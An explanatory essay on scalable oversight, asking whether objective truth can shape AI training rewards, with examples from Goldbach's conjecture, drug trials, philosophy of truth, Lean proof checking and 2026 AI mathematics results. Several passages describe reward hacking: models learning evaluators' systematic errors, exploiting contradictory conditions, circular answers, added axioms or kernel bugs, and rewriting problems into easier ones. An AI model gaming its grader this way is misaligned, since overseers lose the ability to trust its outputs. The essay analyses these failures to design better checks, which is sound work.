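# Can objective truth guide the oversight of AI outputs that humans cannot verify?

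## Being true and being known to be true

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge unaided. Developers train language models in large part by scoring their outputs, and for a long time people could do that scoring themselves, such as by checking whether a summary matched the article or whether a short program ran. As the systems take on longer proofs, larger programs and open scientific questions, people lose that ability. An answer may still be right even if people cannot tell that it is. Before asking whether that helps anyone train a model, this section uses two claims, one from mathematics and one from medicine, to separate an answer's being right from anyone's confidence that it is.

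In 1742 Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler with a guess about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Science News gives the modern form of the guess, which is that every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7, and 28 is 5 + 23. *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the web page of a long computer search, restates the conjecture using r(n), the number of ways to write an even number n as a sum of two primes, ignoring their order. The conjecture is that r(n) is never zero when n is larger than 2.

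Nobody has proved the even Goldbach conjecture. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014) confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18 in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, but a 2026 workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics put it among the problems that current methods probably cannot reach. The long run of successes makes most people confident, even though such a run doesn't guarantee that the pattern continues. For example, a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number never falls below the real count up to 10^19, but mathematicians have proved that it does near 1.4 × 10^316, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* recounts.

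The medical claim is that a new drug will lower the share of patients with a certain heart disease who die within five years. Whether this is true depends on what the drug does in their bodies, and investors' hopes and pharmacologists' doubts don't change that. When the first patient takes the drug, nobody knows yet whether the claim is true.

Each claim has a correct answer, called the ground truth, whether or not anyone has found it (some philosophers dispute this for the first claim, for reasons discussed below). An answer key is the list of answers that comes with a dataset, and the person who wrote it may have made mistakes. Certainty is how confident a person or a system is in an answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes thin out. Off the Kuff's *Has the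 Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which James Maynard of Oxford said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in proof-checking software confirmed the proof a day after the announcement. People became much more certain over that weekend that the hypothesis was true, but whether it was true did not change.

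Evidence bears on the two claims differently. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a computer that checks the even numbers in order will eventually find a counterexample. If it is true, the search will never end, and only a proof can settle the question. No trial can conclusively show that the drug works or that it doesn't. An effective drug can do badly in a trial because sicker patients happened to be assigned to the treated group, and a useless drug can do well through a similar accident. Enrolling more patients makes such accidents less likely but doesn't rule them out.

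### How a judgement becomes a change in the model

In March 2000, the publishers of a book about the conjecture offered a million dollars for a proof. According to Explaining Science (2019), the proof also had to be accepted by other mathematicians, and nobody claimed the money in two years. The publishers needed that condition because they could tell whether a proof was correct only by whether mathematicians accepted it. Similarly, a developer who trains a model can reward an output only for being accepted as true by whoever or whatever judges it.

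An evaluator is the person, model or program whose judgement of an output is used in training. In reinforcement learning, that judgement becomes a number, the reward. The model draws its answer to a question at random, weighted by the probability of each possible answer, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. The evaluator scores each answer. A training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that answers that scored better than usual become more probable and answers that scored worse become less probable. This cycle repeats over many questions. When the evaluators are people, developers commonly train a second model to predict their preferences and use it for most of the scoring. The term "training signal" includes both rewards and labels, which are answers that a model learns to reproduce directly.

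The algebra makes the publishers' difficulty plain. For a question q, the algorithm tries to raise the expected reward

Σ π(a | q) · r(q, a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, π(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and r(q, a) is the reward for it. The correct answer appears nowhere in the expression. It can influence the model only through r.

In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who ran experiments on this problem at OpenAI, asks his audience to imagine a yes/no task whose ground truth is "out there somewhere" but usually unavailable to the people doing the training, who have only proxies for it. His examples are whether a statement is true, which of two replies is better, and whether a person was harmed somewhere in a long series of actions by an AI agent. He grants that many such tasks are fuzzy and may have no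 single clear answer, which is hard to reconcile with a truth that is out there. His description fits "is the statement true?" well but fits "which reply is less offensive?" badly, because a reply's offensiveness may depend entirely on human judgement.

Leike describes scalable oversight as training AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. The hope is that judging work is easier than producing it, and easier still with a capable assistant. The field's most ambitious goal is to reward models for telling the truth even when no human knows it or could verify it, as the sciences have sometimes managed to do with human researchers.

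The phrase "ground truth" has three uses, and an argument can go wrong by switching between them. One use is to define what "correct" means. For example, the answer "yes" to Goldbach's question is correct if r(n) is never zero. This definition doesn't require a method of finding out whether r(n) is ever zero.

Ground truth can also shape the training signal, but rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that people can tell whether its solutions are correct. In one of Leike's experiments, researchers used an answer key to reward a model for reaching the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct got worse at it.

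Experimenters can also use the ground truth to measure a method afterwards, whether or not they used it in training. Leike and his colleagues trained a model to point out bugs in code, then asked people to judge programs that had already passed or failed a set of tests. The judges could not run the programs or write tests. They did better on average with the critic model's comments, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and Leike's own verdict was "maybe". The experimenters had the test results throughout and used them to grade the critic. In ordinary use, on code that has no tests, that check would not be available.

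The definition doesn't require any connection between the fact and the people or programs doing the scoring, but the other two jobs do. This suggests that a truth can guide training only if some process makes the training signal depend on it, though nobody needs to be certain of each answer. That thesis has to be tested on different kinds of questions.

Leike describes a way to produce labels that depend on the truth even though no one can be certain of them. Experimenters take a model's reply of unknown quality and deliberately add a flaw. The altered version is most likely worse, so they label the original as the better of the two. No one can vouch for any particular pair, since the original may already have been hopeless or the supposed flaw may have done no damage, but over thousands of pairs the labels are right more often than wrong. Leike adds that much depends on which flaws the experimenters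 insert, and that natural-looking ones are hard to make.

People can also be certain of a verdict when the reward does not depend on the truth. If a panel scores attempted proofs of Goldbach's conjecture by how confident they sound, its members may be completely certain of their verdicts, but the reward will be the same whether the proofs are valid or not. A rough test for dependence is to imagine that the fact were otherwise and ask whether the reward would probably have changed. If the drug had been useless, more of the treated patients would have died, and a reward based on the trial would tend to be lower. The test needs rewording for mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false. The mathematical version compares many claims, some true and some false, and asks whether the true ones receive higher rewards.

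### One thousand yes/no questions

How certain a training signal needs to be depends on the kind of mistakes it contains. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 yes/no questions, each with an objectively correct answer. Evaluators label every question, and the model earns 1 point for each answer that matches the label.

Let the evaluators err at random: each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others and of anything in the question. A model that always answers truthfully then expects 0.9 points a question, or 900 in all. Could it do better? If it tells the truth on k of the questions and the opposite on the rest, it expects

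0.9k + 0.1(1,000 − k) = 100 + 0.8k,

which is largest when k is 1,000. So complete truthfulness earns the most, even though about 100 of the labels are wrong and nobody knows which. In any single round the number of wrong labels will stray from 100, typically by nine or ten, and the model has no way to profit from the straying.

The argument still holds when evaluators are much less accurate. With an error rate of 40%, truthful answers earn 600 points on average and systematic lying earns 400. The model needs more examples to detect this smaller gap, but truthfulness still earns more. At 50% the gap disappears and the labels carry no information, and above 50% lying earns more.

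Now suppose the evaluators get exactly 100 questions wrong in a pattern, perhaps because they share a popular belief that is mistaken on those questions. A model that has learned what the evaluators think gives the popular answer on those 100 and the true answer on the other 900, so it earns all 1,000 points, while a truthful model earns 900. The evaluators' error rate is 10% in both cases, but which behaviour the reward favours depends on whether the model can predict the mistakes, so a developer can't tell from the rate alone.

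Real evaluators will fall between the two. Suppose they are wrong on 60% of 100 recognisable questions and make 40 mistakes at random on the other 900, which again comes to 100 errors. A truthful model has an expected score of 40 + 860 = 900, while a model that contradicts the truth on the recognisable hundred has an expected score of 60 + 860 = 920. If the evaluators were wrong on only 40% of that hundred, contradicting the truth there would lower the expected score. For truthfulness to earn the highest expected score, the labels must therefore be right more often than wrong within every group of questions that the model can tell apart, not just overall. A more capable model can tell more groups apart.

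Random errors are harmless only while the model cannot learn them individually. If it is trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 questions with the same labels, it can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones and score the full 1,000, but this won't help it on new questions. The totals also show which behaviour the reward favours, but training may not produce that behaviour. The model will not exploit the evaluators' blind spot if it cannot identify it, and if it lacks the relevant knowledge, it cannot be truthful however well the reward is designed.

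Both test claims are open to systematic error. If doctors quietly steer healthier patients towards a new drug, almost any drug will look good, and a model rewarded for predicting the results will learn the effect of the doctors' choices along with the effect of the drug. Assigning patients at random turns this bias into random error, so truthful predictions still score best on average. Random assignment can't fix the problem in mathematics, where a marker who skims long calculations will repeatedly miss the errors in them.

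A developer cannot tell from the evaluators' labels whether her model is truthful or shares their false belief, because those labels give the truthful model 90% and the other 100%. She needs a better source of truth, and Leike names two that researchers have relied on. They can observe the outcome, by running the code or performing the experiment, or they can use sandwiching, which means paying people with more expertise than the original evaluators to label the same questions and comparing the results. He expects both methods to stop working eventually. At some point there will be no better experts to hire, and some questions, such as whether an agent's plan would hurt someone, should not be answered by carrying out the plan.

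### Whether there is an answer when nobody could find it

The example rested on the assumption that each of the 1,000 questions had a true yes-or-no answer, whether or not the evaluators could establish it. Philosophers call this bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. It is a natural principle for a realist. Realism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truth, holds that the world exists independently of how anyone thinks about it and that our claims are about that world. So a claim is true or false depending on how the world is, regardless of our means of finding out.

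The British philosopher Michael Dummett, who did most to sharpen the opposing view, argued that to understand a sentence is to be able to recognise evidence for or against it. If so, it is unclear what could make a sentence true when no possible evidence bears on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains the dispute through Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A realist about numbers can suppose that the conjecture is true even though no proof of it is possible. An intuitionist, a member of the school of mathematics from which Dummett took his model, replies that only a proof could make it true. If there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, nothing gives the conjecture a truth value.

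The quarrel has practical consequences. Suppose a mathematician proves that R follows from P, and also that R follows from the denial of P. In classical logic that proves R, since P must be either true or false. The intuitionist does not accept the step until somebody has proved P or disproved it. Anyone who builds a grader for mathematical proofs has to decide which of them to follow, and some proofs will earn a reward under one decision and none under the other. (Even a realist has to allow that no single system of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic, a point that matters more once a proof checker does the grading.)

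For the realist, an answer can be correct even if nobody can confirm it. The Stanford entry gives the empirical example of whether there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect before the universe ends. The realist thinks that either there is uranium there or there is not. A verificationist, who identifies truth with the possibility of verification, has no reason to think so.

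Whether an anti-realist accepts talk of truths that humans cannot verify depends on what "cannot" means. If it means that these evaluators cannot confirm the answer with the time and instruments they have, Dummett's followers accept the phrase. The drug's effect before the trial is an example, because a way to find out exists but nobody has used it yet. If it means that no possible investigation could confirm the answer, they hold that there are no such truths. Most questions on which people want to supervise AI are hard in the first way. Dummett also held that each subject needs its own argument, so one might be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past. A person can consistently think that the drug claim has a settled answer and doubt that Goldbach's conjecture does.

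The 1,000-question example does not require all of realism either. Crispin Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, objected to treating bivalence and evidence-transcending truth as a single commitment. Someone who accepts bivalence for questions we have no guaranteed way of deciding must admit that we cannot guarantee that every truth is decidable. But concluding that some truth might actually be unverifiable requires a further step, from "we cannot guarantee it" to "it might be otherwise", which an intuitionist can reject. A developer may therefore assume that every question in her dataset has an answer without holding that any of those answers might lie beyond all possible evidence.

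In 1963, however, Frederic Fitch published a short argument that some truths are beyond anyone's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports that it came to him in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church. Suppose a jar of tablets burned before anyone counted them, and let p be the fact that the number of tablets was even. Nobody ever knows p. The argument uses the longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p".

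1. The longer statement is true, by the description of the case.
2. Suppose that somebody at some time knew it. Whoever knows two things joined by "and" knows each of them, so this person knows that p, and also knows that nobody ever knows that p.
3. Whatever a person knows is true. So nobody ever knows that p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other: somebody knows that p, and nobody does.
5. So nobody could know the longer statement, although it is true.

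If there is even one truth that nobody ever knows, there is another that nobody could know. So anyone who says that all truths are knowable must also say that all truths are known, which no one believes. This is a problem for anti-realists who hold that a truth must be knowable. According to the encyclopedia, there is no consensus on whether the proof contains a mistake, or on where the mistake would be.

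One defence is to adopt intuitionistic logic, in which it still follows that there are no unknown truths, but not that every truth is known. The anti-realist must then accept that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is not the case, which is a strange result outside mathematics. Applied to the drug, it means that if nobody ever learns that the drug works, it does not work. Some philosophers are willing to accept such consequences as part of an epistemic theory of truth. Most people will think that a compound abandoned in a freezer might have saved lives, even if nobody ever learned that it worked.

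Another defence narrows the principle. Neil Tennant proposed that only truths that someone could know without contradiction need be knowable, which excludes Fitch's longer statement. Dummett himself restricted the principle to basic statements and defined the truth of complex ones in terms of them. Critics call such restrictions ad hoc. Timothy Williamson constructed a variant of the paradox that was meant to work despite Tennant's restriction, but Tennant disputes that it does.

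If Fitch's argument is sound, "a correct answer nobody can confirm" has real instances, but the argument gives little reason to expect them in a training set. The longer statement cannot be known because it includes the claim that part of it is unknown. Anyone who counted the tablets before the fire could have known the short statement inside it, that their number was even. Tennant makes much the same distinction. He holds that Fitch has found truths that logic alone makes unknowable, and that it is a separate question whether any subject matter, such as the infinite run of even numbers or a region of space too far away to visit, contains truths that are unknowable because of what they are about.

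## Proofs checked by computer

Truth can affect a reward about as directly in mathematics as anywhere, because a program can check a proof. The proof must be formal, meaning that it is written in a language exact enough for the program to test each step without any information about the theorem's subject. A developer can reward a model whenever the program accepts its proof, even if no person could follow the argument.

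Mathematicians wanted such programs long before anyone used them to train a model. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts Thomas Hales's trouble with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

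In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n larger than 2. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, according to a post about the theorem by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In August 2026, Claude rewrote a later version of Wiles's proof in a form that a computer could check.

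### How a proof assistant reaches a verdict

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Claude used Lean, which is also a programming language and which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming. A statement corresponds to a type, which is a description of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a piece of data of that type. Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

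```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, h is a proof of "P and Q", and the part after the last colon is the claim to prove, "Q and P". The second line is the proof term. A proof of an "and" statement is a pair, with one proof for each half. So h.right is a proof of Q, h.left is a proof of P, and putting them in that order gives a proof of "Q and P".

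The kernel, a small program inside Lean, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type in the statement. Here the two match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had put h.left first, Lean would have rejected the theorem, because h.left is a proof of P and that position requires a proof of Q.

Few people write long proofs this way. They use tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases", and a much larger part of Lean turns them into proof terms. Mistakes in that part rarely matter, because the kernel checks the finished term wherever it came from. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the author was a careful mathematician or a language model that often makes things up.

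Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The axiom propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, such as 1/2 and 2/4, which count as the same number. Classical.choice picks an element from any collection that has at least one. Mathematicians can use it to prove in Lean that "P or not P" holds for every statement P, so a developer who builds a grader on standard Lean has already chosen classical logic over intuitionistic logic.

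### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for this kind of work, tested whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents, copies of Claude working in parallel, lost track of the project's state. The successful run began on 7 August and used Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a unified tree of mathematical statements with Lean proofs as the links. The agents started with Fermat's theorem at the top of the tree, reduced it to simpler and simpler statements, and proved those.

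According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's 1995 argument. Very roughly, a solution to Fermat's equation would produce a curve with peculiar properties. This curve would have to correspond to a highly symmetrical function of a particular kind, but no such function exists.

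The agents proved the last open statement on the evening of 17 August. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the community's main library of formal mathematics. It builds on Mathlib and adapts 106 files from two other projects. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads one of those projects, explains in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller exponents.

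Prove2Me checks each theorem separately and assumes the statements below it in the tree, so its check alone can't rule out a circle in which A rests on B and B rests on A. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team therefore recompiled all the theorems outside it. The next day they built them as a single project, with a setting that makes the build fail if the final theorem rests on anything beyond the three standard axioms. They also ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in a separate reference file and put the whole proof through the kernel again. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel in another programming language, also accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code himself, and it passed comparator.

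Claude produced about six billion tokens (pieces of words) during the run. Buzzard received £1 million for five years of work on his own project, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than that in eleven days. Checking is far cheaper, but a clean build still takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

Buzzard says the world learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's theorem from the run. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. He thinks the run matters because it shows how well machines can formalize research mathematics, including parts of the literature that he trusts less.

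The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of how much certainty a proof checker's verdict can create. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that Levent Alpöge acknowledged publishing it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The specialists who confirmed it a day later were fully confident because they had checked the code, since nobody had had time to absorb the argument. A set of slides from Lean (2026) describes a smaller precedent, in which Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems and a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

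### From verdict to reward

To train a model with such verdicts, a developer fixes a statement q, has the model write a proof a, and sets the reward r(q, a) to 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is the probability that the model writes a proof the kernel accepts. If the axioms are true and the kernel has no faults, the reward for a false statement is always 0, however persuasive the model's argument for it. The reward for a true statement is also 0 unless the model finds a proof.

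This makes hard theorems poor training material. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a certain theorem on each try, and the developer gives it 100 tries. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they all fail, every attempt gets the same score of 0, so the model learns nothing. The developer therefore needs a large supply of theorems that the model can sometimes prove.

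To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and DeepMind trained it on its successes so that it could move on to harder ones. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct proof of that statement, even if it doesn't solve the original problem.

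At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program solved a geometry problem, and their combined score was high enough for a silver medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. The *Nature* paper about this result dates from November 2025, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

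By August 2026 Claude's agents were writing the formal statements as well as the proofs, about 30,000 of them in the Fermat run. The kernel's verdicts guided that run, because every agent could build on a theorem once the kernel had accepted it. A developer could use the same verdicts as rewards. Anthropic reports that Claude also uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas when it looks for new results, much as it uses numerical simulations.

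### Whether the formal statement is the one people meant

The kernel settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone else has to judge whether that statement matches the original question. Subtraction gives a small example of how they can come apart. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since there is nothing below 0, subtraction on them stops there, and 3 − 5 is 0. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

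```lean
example (n : Nat) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega
example (n : Int) : n - (n + 1) = -1 := by omega
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers, `Int` for the integers, which include the negative numbers, and `omega` is a tactic for simple arithmetic. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the two minus signs stand for different operations. But if a developer wants to know whether n − (n + 1) can equal 0 for an integer n, and the translator writes `Nat` by mistake, a model can earn the full reward for the wrong answer.

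The same slip can also make a true claim unprovable. For integers, (a − b) + b always equals a, but this fails for Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0 and (3 − 5) + 5 is therefore 5. A model with the right answer then cannot earn the reward for it. The slip does not affect every statement. Goldbach's conjecture can be stated as the claim that every even n above 2 has a prime p for which n − p is also prime. This is still correct with the natural numbers' subtraction, because any p larger than n gives 0, which is not prime.

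Contradictory conditions are more dangerous. A theorem that starts "if n is both even and odd" can be proved whatever it concludes, because no number meets the condition. Such a contradiction can be hard to spot in a statement with a dozen conditions, and rewarding a model for proofs gives it an incentive to find one.

Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a language model may rewrite a problem into something easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Comparator guards against this if people write the statement beforehand in a file that the model can't alter.

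Open questions make that harder because nobody knows in advance which answer to ask for. According to the documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a challenge can leave a definition blank so that the solution fills in whether a conjecture is true or false. Comparator can then guarantee that the solution uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. But a model could fill the blank with the conjecture itself, then prove that the conjecture is true if and only if it is true. The kernel would accept this proof because it is valid, but the proof wouldn't show whether the conjecture is true. A person or a stricter program therefore has to check what the solution put in the blank.

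In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had a language model translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, and it translated 25.3% of them perfectly. Models are much better now, so that figure is mainly of historical interest, but the Fermat run still produced faulty statements. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last morning one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

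None of this cast doubt on the final theorem. The kernel would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma, and however oddly the agents defined things, their proof had to end at Fermat's statement. To trust the result, people had to read only one line about adding powers of whole numbers, and could rely on the kernel to check the other 13 million lines. Reusing the theorems inside the proof requires more caution. Several have the names of famous results but cover only the special cases that the proof needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

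The Riemann hypothesis takes more definitions to state, which left more room for error, but it helped that the prover had not written the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version in Mathlib the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, has been more disputed. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean's checks while mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question.

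### Axioms and faults in the checker

A model could also cheat by declaring the conjecture to be an axiom and deriving it in one step, so a grader needs a list of permitted axioms. In the Lean community's online chat, Rute (2025) conceded that an extra axiom might sometimes stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but he thought each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

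The kernel is software, and it has had bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed by the developers in July, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. In training, a bug like that would be a systematic error, and a model that found it could earn the reward on every question. The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. This works less well against someone who looks for a separate bug in each kernel and exploits them together.

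The checks on the Riemann hypothesis went further. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, will still wait for publication, at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers paying. A developer training a model cannot wait two years for each reward, so they have to rely on the checkers.

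### Truths that earn no reward

A reward for accepted proofs pays nothing for a truth that nobody manages to prove. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number N is not the sum of two primes. A program can confirm this by taking each prime p up to N/2 and finding that N − p is never prime. This would take a while. Since N must lie beyond the 4 × 10¹⁸ that computers have already searched, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ primes to try. At a billion a second the job would last about a year and a half. But it would end, and its steps would amount to a formal proof that the conjecture is false. (Fermat's theorem would have been much easier to refute, with four numbers and one sum.)

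If the conjecture is true, only a proof can settle it, and a proof may not exist. A model's failure to prove the conjecture is therefore no reason to think it false, since the model would also fail to prove any truth beyond its abilities.

A developer who labels conjectures false because no proof was found can introduce systematic error even with a perfect checker. Suppose a model works on 100 conjectures, of which 60 are true and 40 false. It proves 30 of the true ones and refutes 20 of the false ones, which leaves 50 open, 30 of them true. If the developer labels all 50 "false", 60% of those labels are wrong, and a model that can recognise hard problems will get more reward by calling them false than by answering truthfully. It is better to leave them unlabelled. Training then teaches the model nothing false about the open conjectures, but it doesn't teach the model to answer them either.

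With more time or a better model, she might settle some of the 50. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no amount of effort would settle every mathematical statement. His first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it, applies to any formal system that can carry out basic arithmetic, has axioms a program can list, and never proves both a statement and its denial. Every such system leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. Gödel's own construction works as follows.

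1. Give every statement and every proof in the system a code number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with whole numbers.
2. Use such calculations to build a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G.
3. Suppose the system proved G. Some number would be the code of that proof. The system could carry out the calculation and so prove that the number exists, which contradicts G. It would then have proved both G and its denial, which the first condition rules out.
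4. So the system has no proof of G. Since G is true exactly when it has no proof, G is true.

Lean with its standard axioms meets the conditions, assuming it is consistent. So for some true statements of arithmetic, every possible output earns 0, regardless of training. The developer could add G to the permitted axioms, but some other true statement would be unprovable in the enlarged system. In practice, this limit rarely stops a model. Every output also earns 0 when a theorem's shortest proof is too long for any computer to write, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the reward alone.

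Lean's axioms may be unable to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture. If so, the conjecture is true, because if it were false, it would have a counterexample that could be used to disprove it. So nobody can prove from Lean's axioms alone that they leave the conjecture undecided, because such a proof would show that no counterexample exists and would therefore prove the conjecture.

In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. Lean's three axioms don't decide it either. No calculation could produce a counterexample, so the fact that the axioms don't decide the hypothesis is no clue to whether it is true. A model could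 earn a reward for proving that the axioms of set theory don't decide it, because that is a theorem, but not for settling the hypothesis itself.

The developer could make the question answerable by permitting one more axiom. Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which admits only sets that mathematicians can build by explicit definitions, implies the hypothesis, while Martin's maximum, which admits many more sets, contradicts it. The kernel would accept a proof from either axiom. But the reward would then depend on which axiom she had picked, and if there is a fact about the sizes of infinite sets, as realists hold, that fact would not have influenced what the model learned.

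## Mathematical results without a computer-checked proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out the steps that a trained reader can fill in. A prose proof is valid or invalid just as objectively as a formal one, but Lean's kernel can't check it. A developer who wants to reward a model for valid prose proofs therefore needs another judge, and every available judge makes mistakes.

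On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity (a point where the flow stops being smooth) in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalization. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalize and check it.

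Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written proof and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the kernel checked a different proof from the one mathematicians read in the paper, and the paper's argument could be wrong even if its conclusion is true.

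### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. They form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

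Most of these results have no formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalized. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a count by problem, with 127 of the 372 formalized, or 34%. The figures probably differ because one problem can have several results. OpenAI warns that some of the unformalized results could contain issues.

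Any errors are likely to be concentrated in the results without a formal proof. Suppose a release has 100 results, 90 with valid proofs and 10 with broken ones, and 42 of the valid proofs have been formalized in Lean. Lean won't accept a broken proof until someone fixes it, so all 10 broken proofs are among the 58 results that haven't been formalized. The error rate among those is about 17%, compared with 10% for the whole release.

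OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the mistakes, while Infobae, drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

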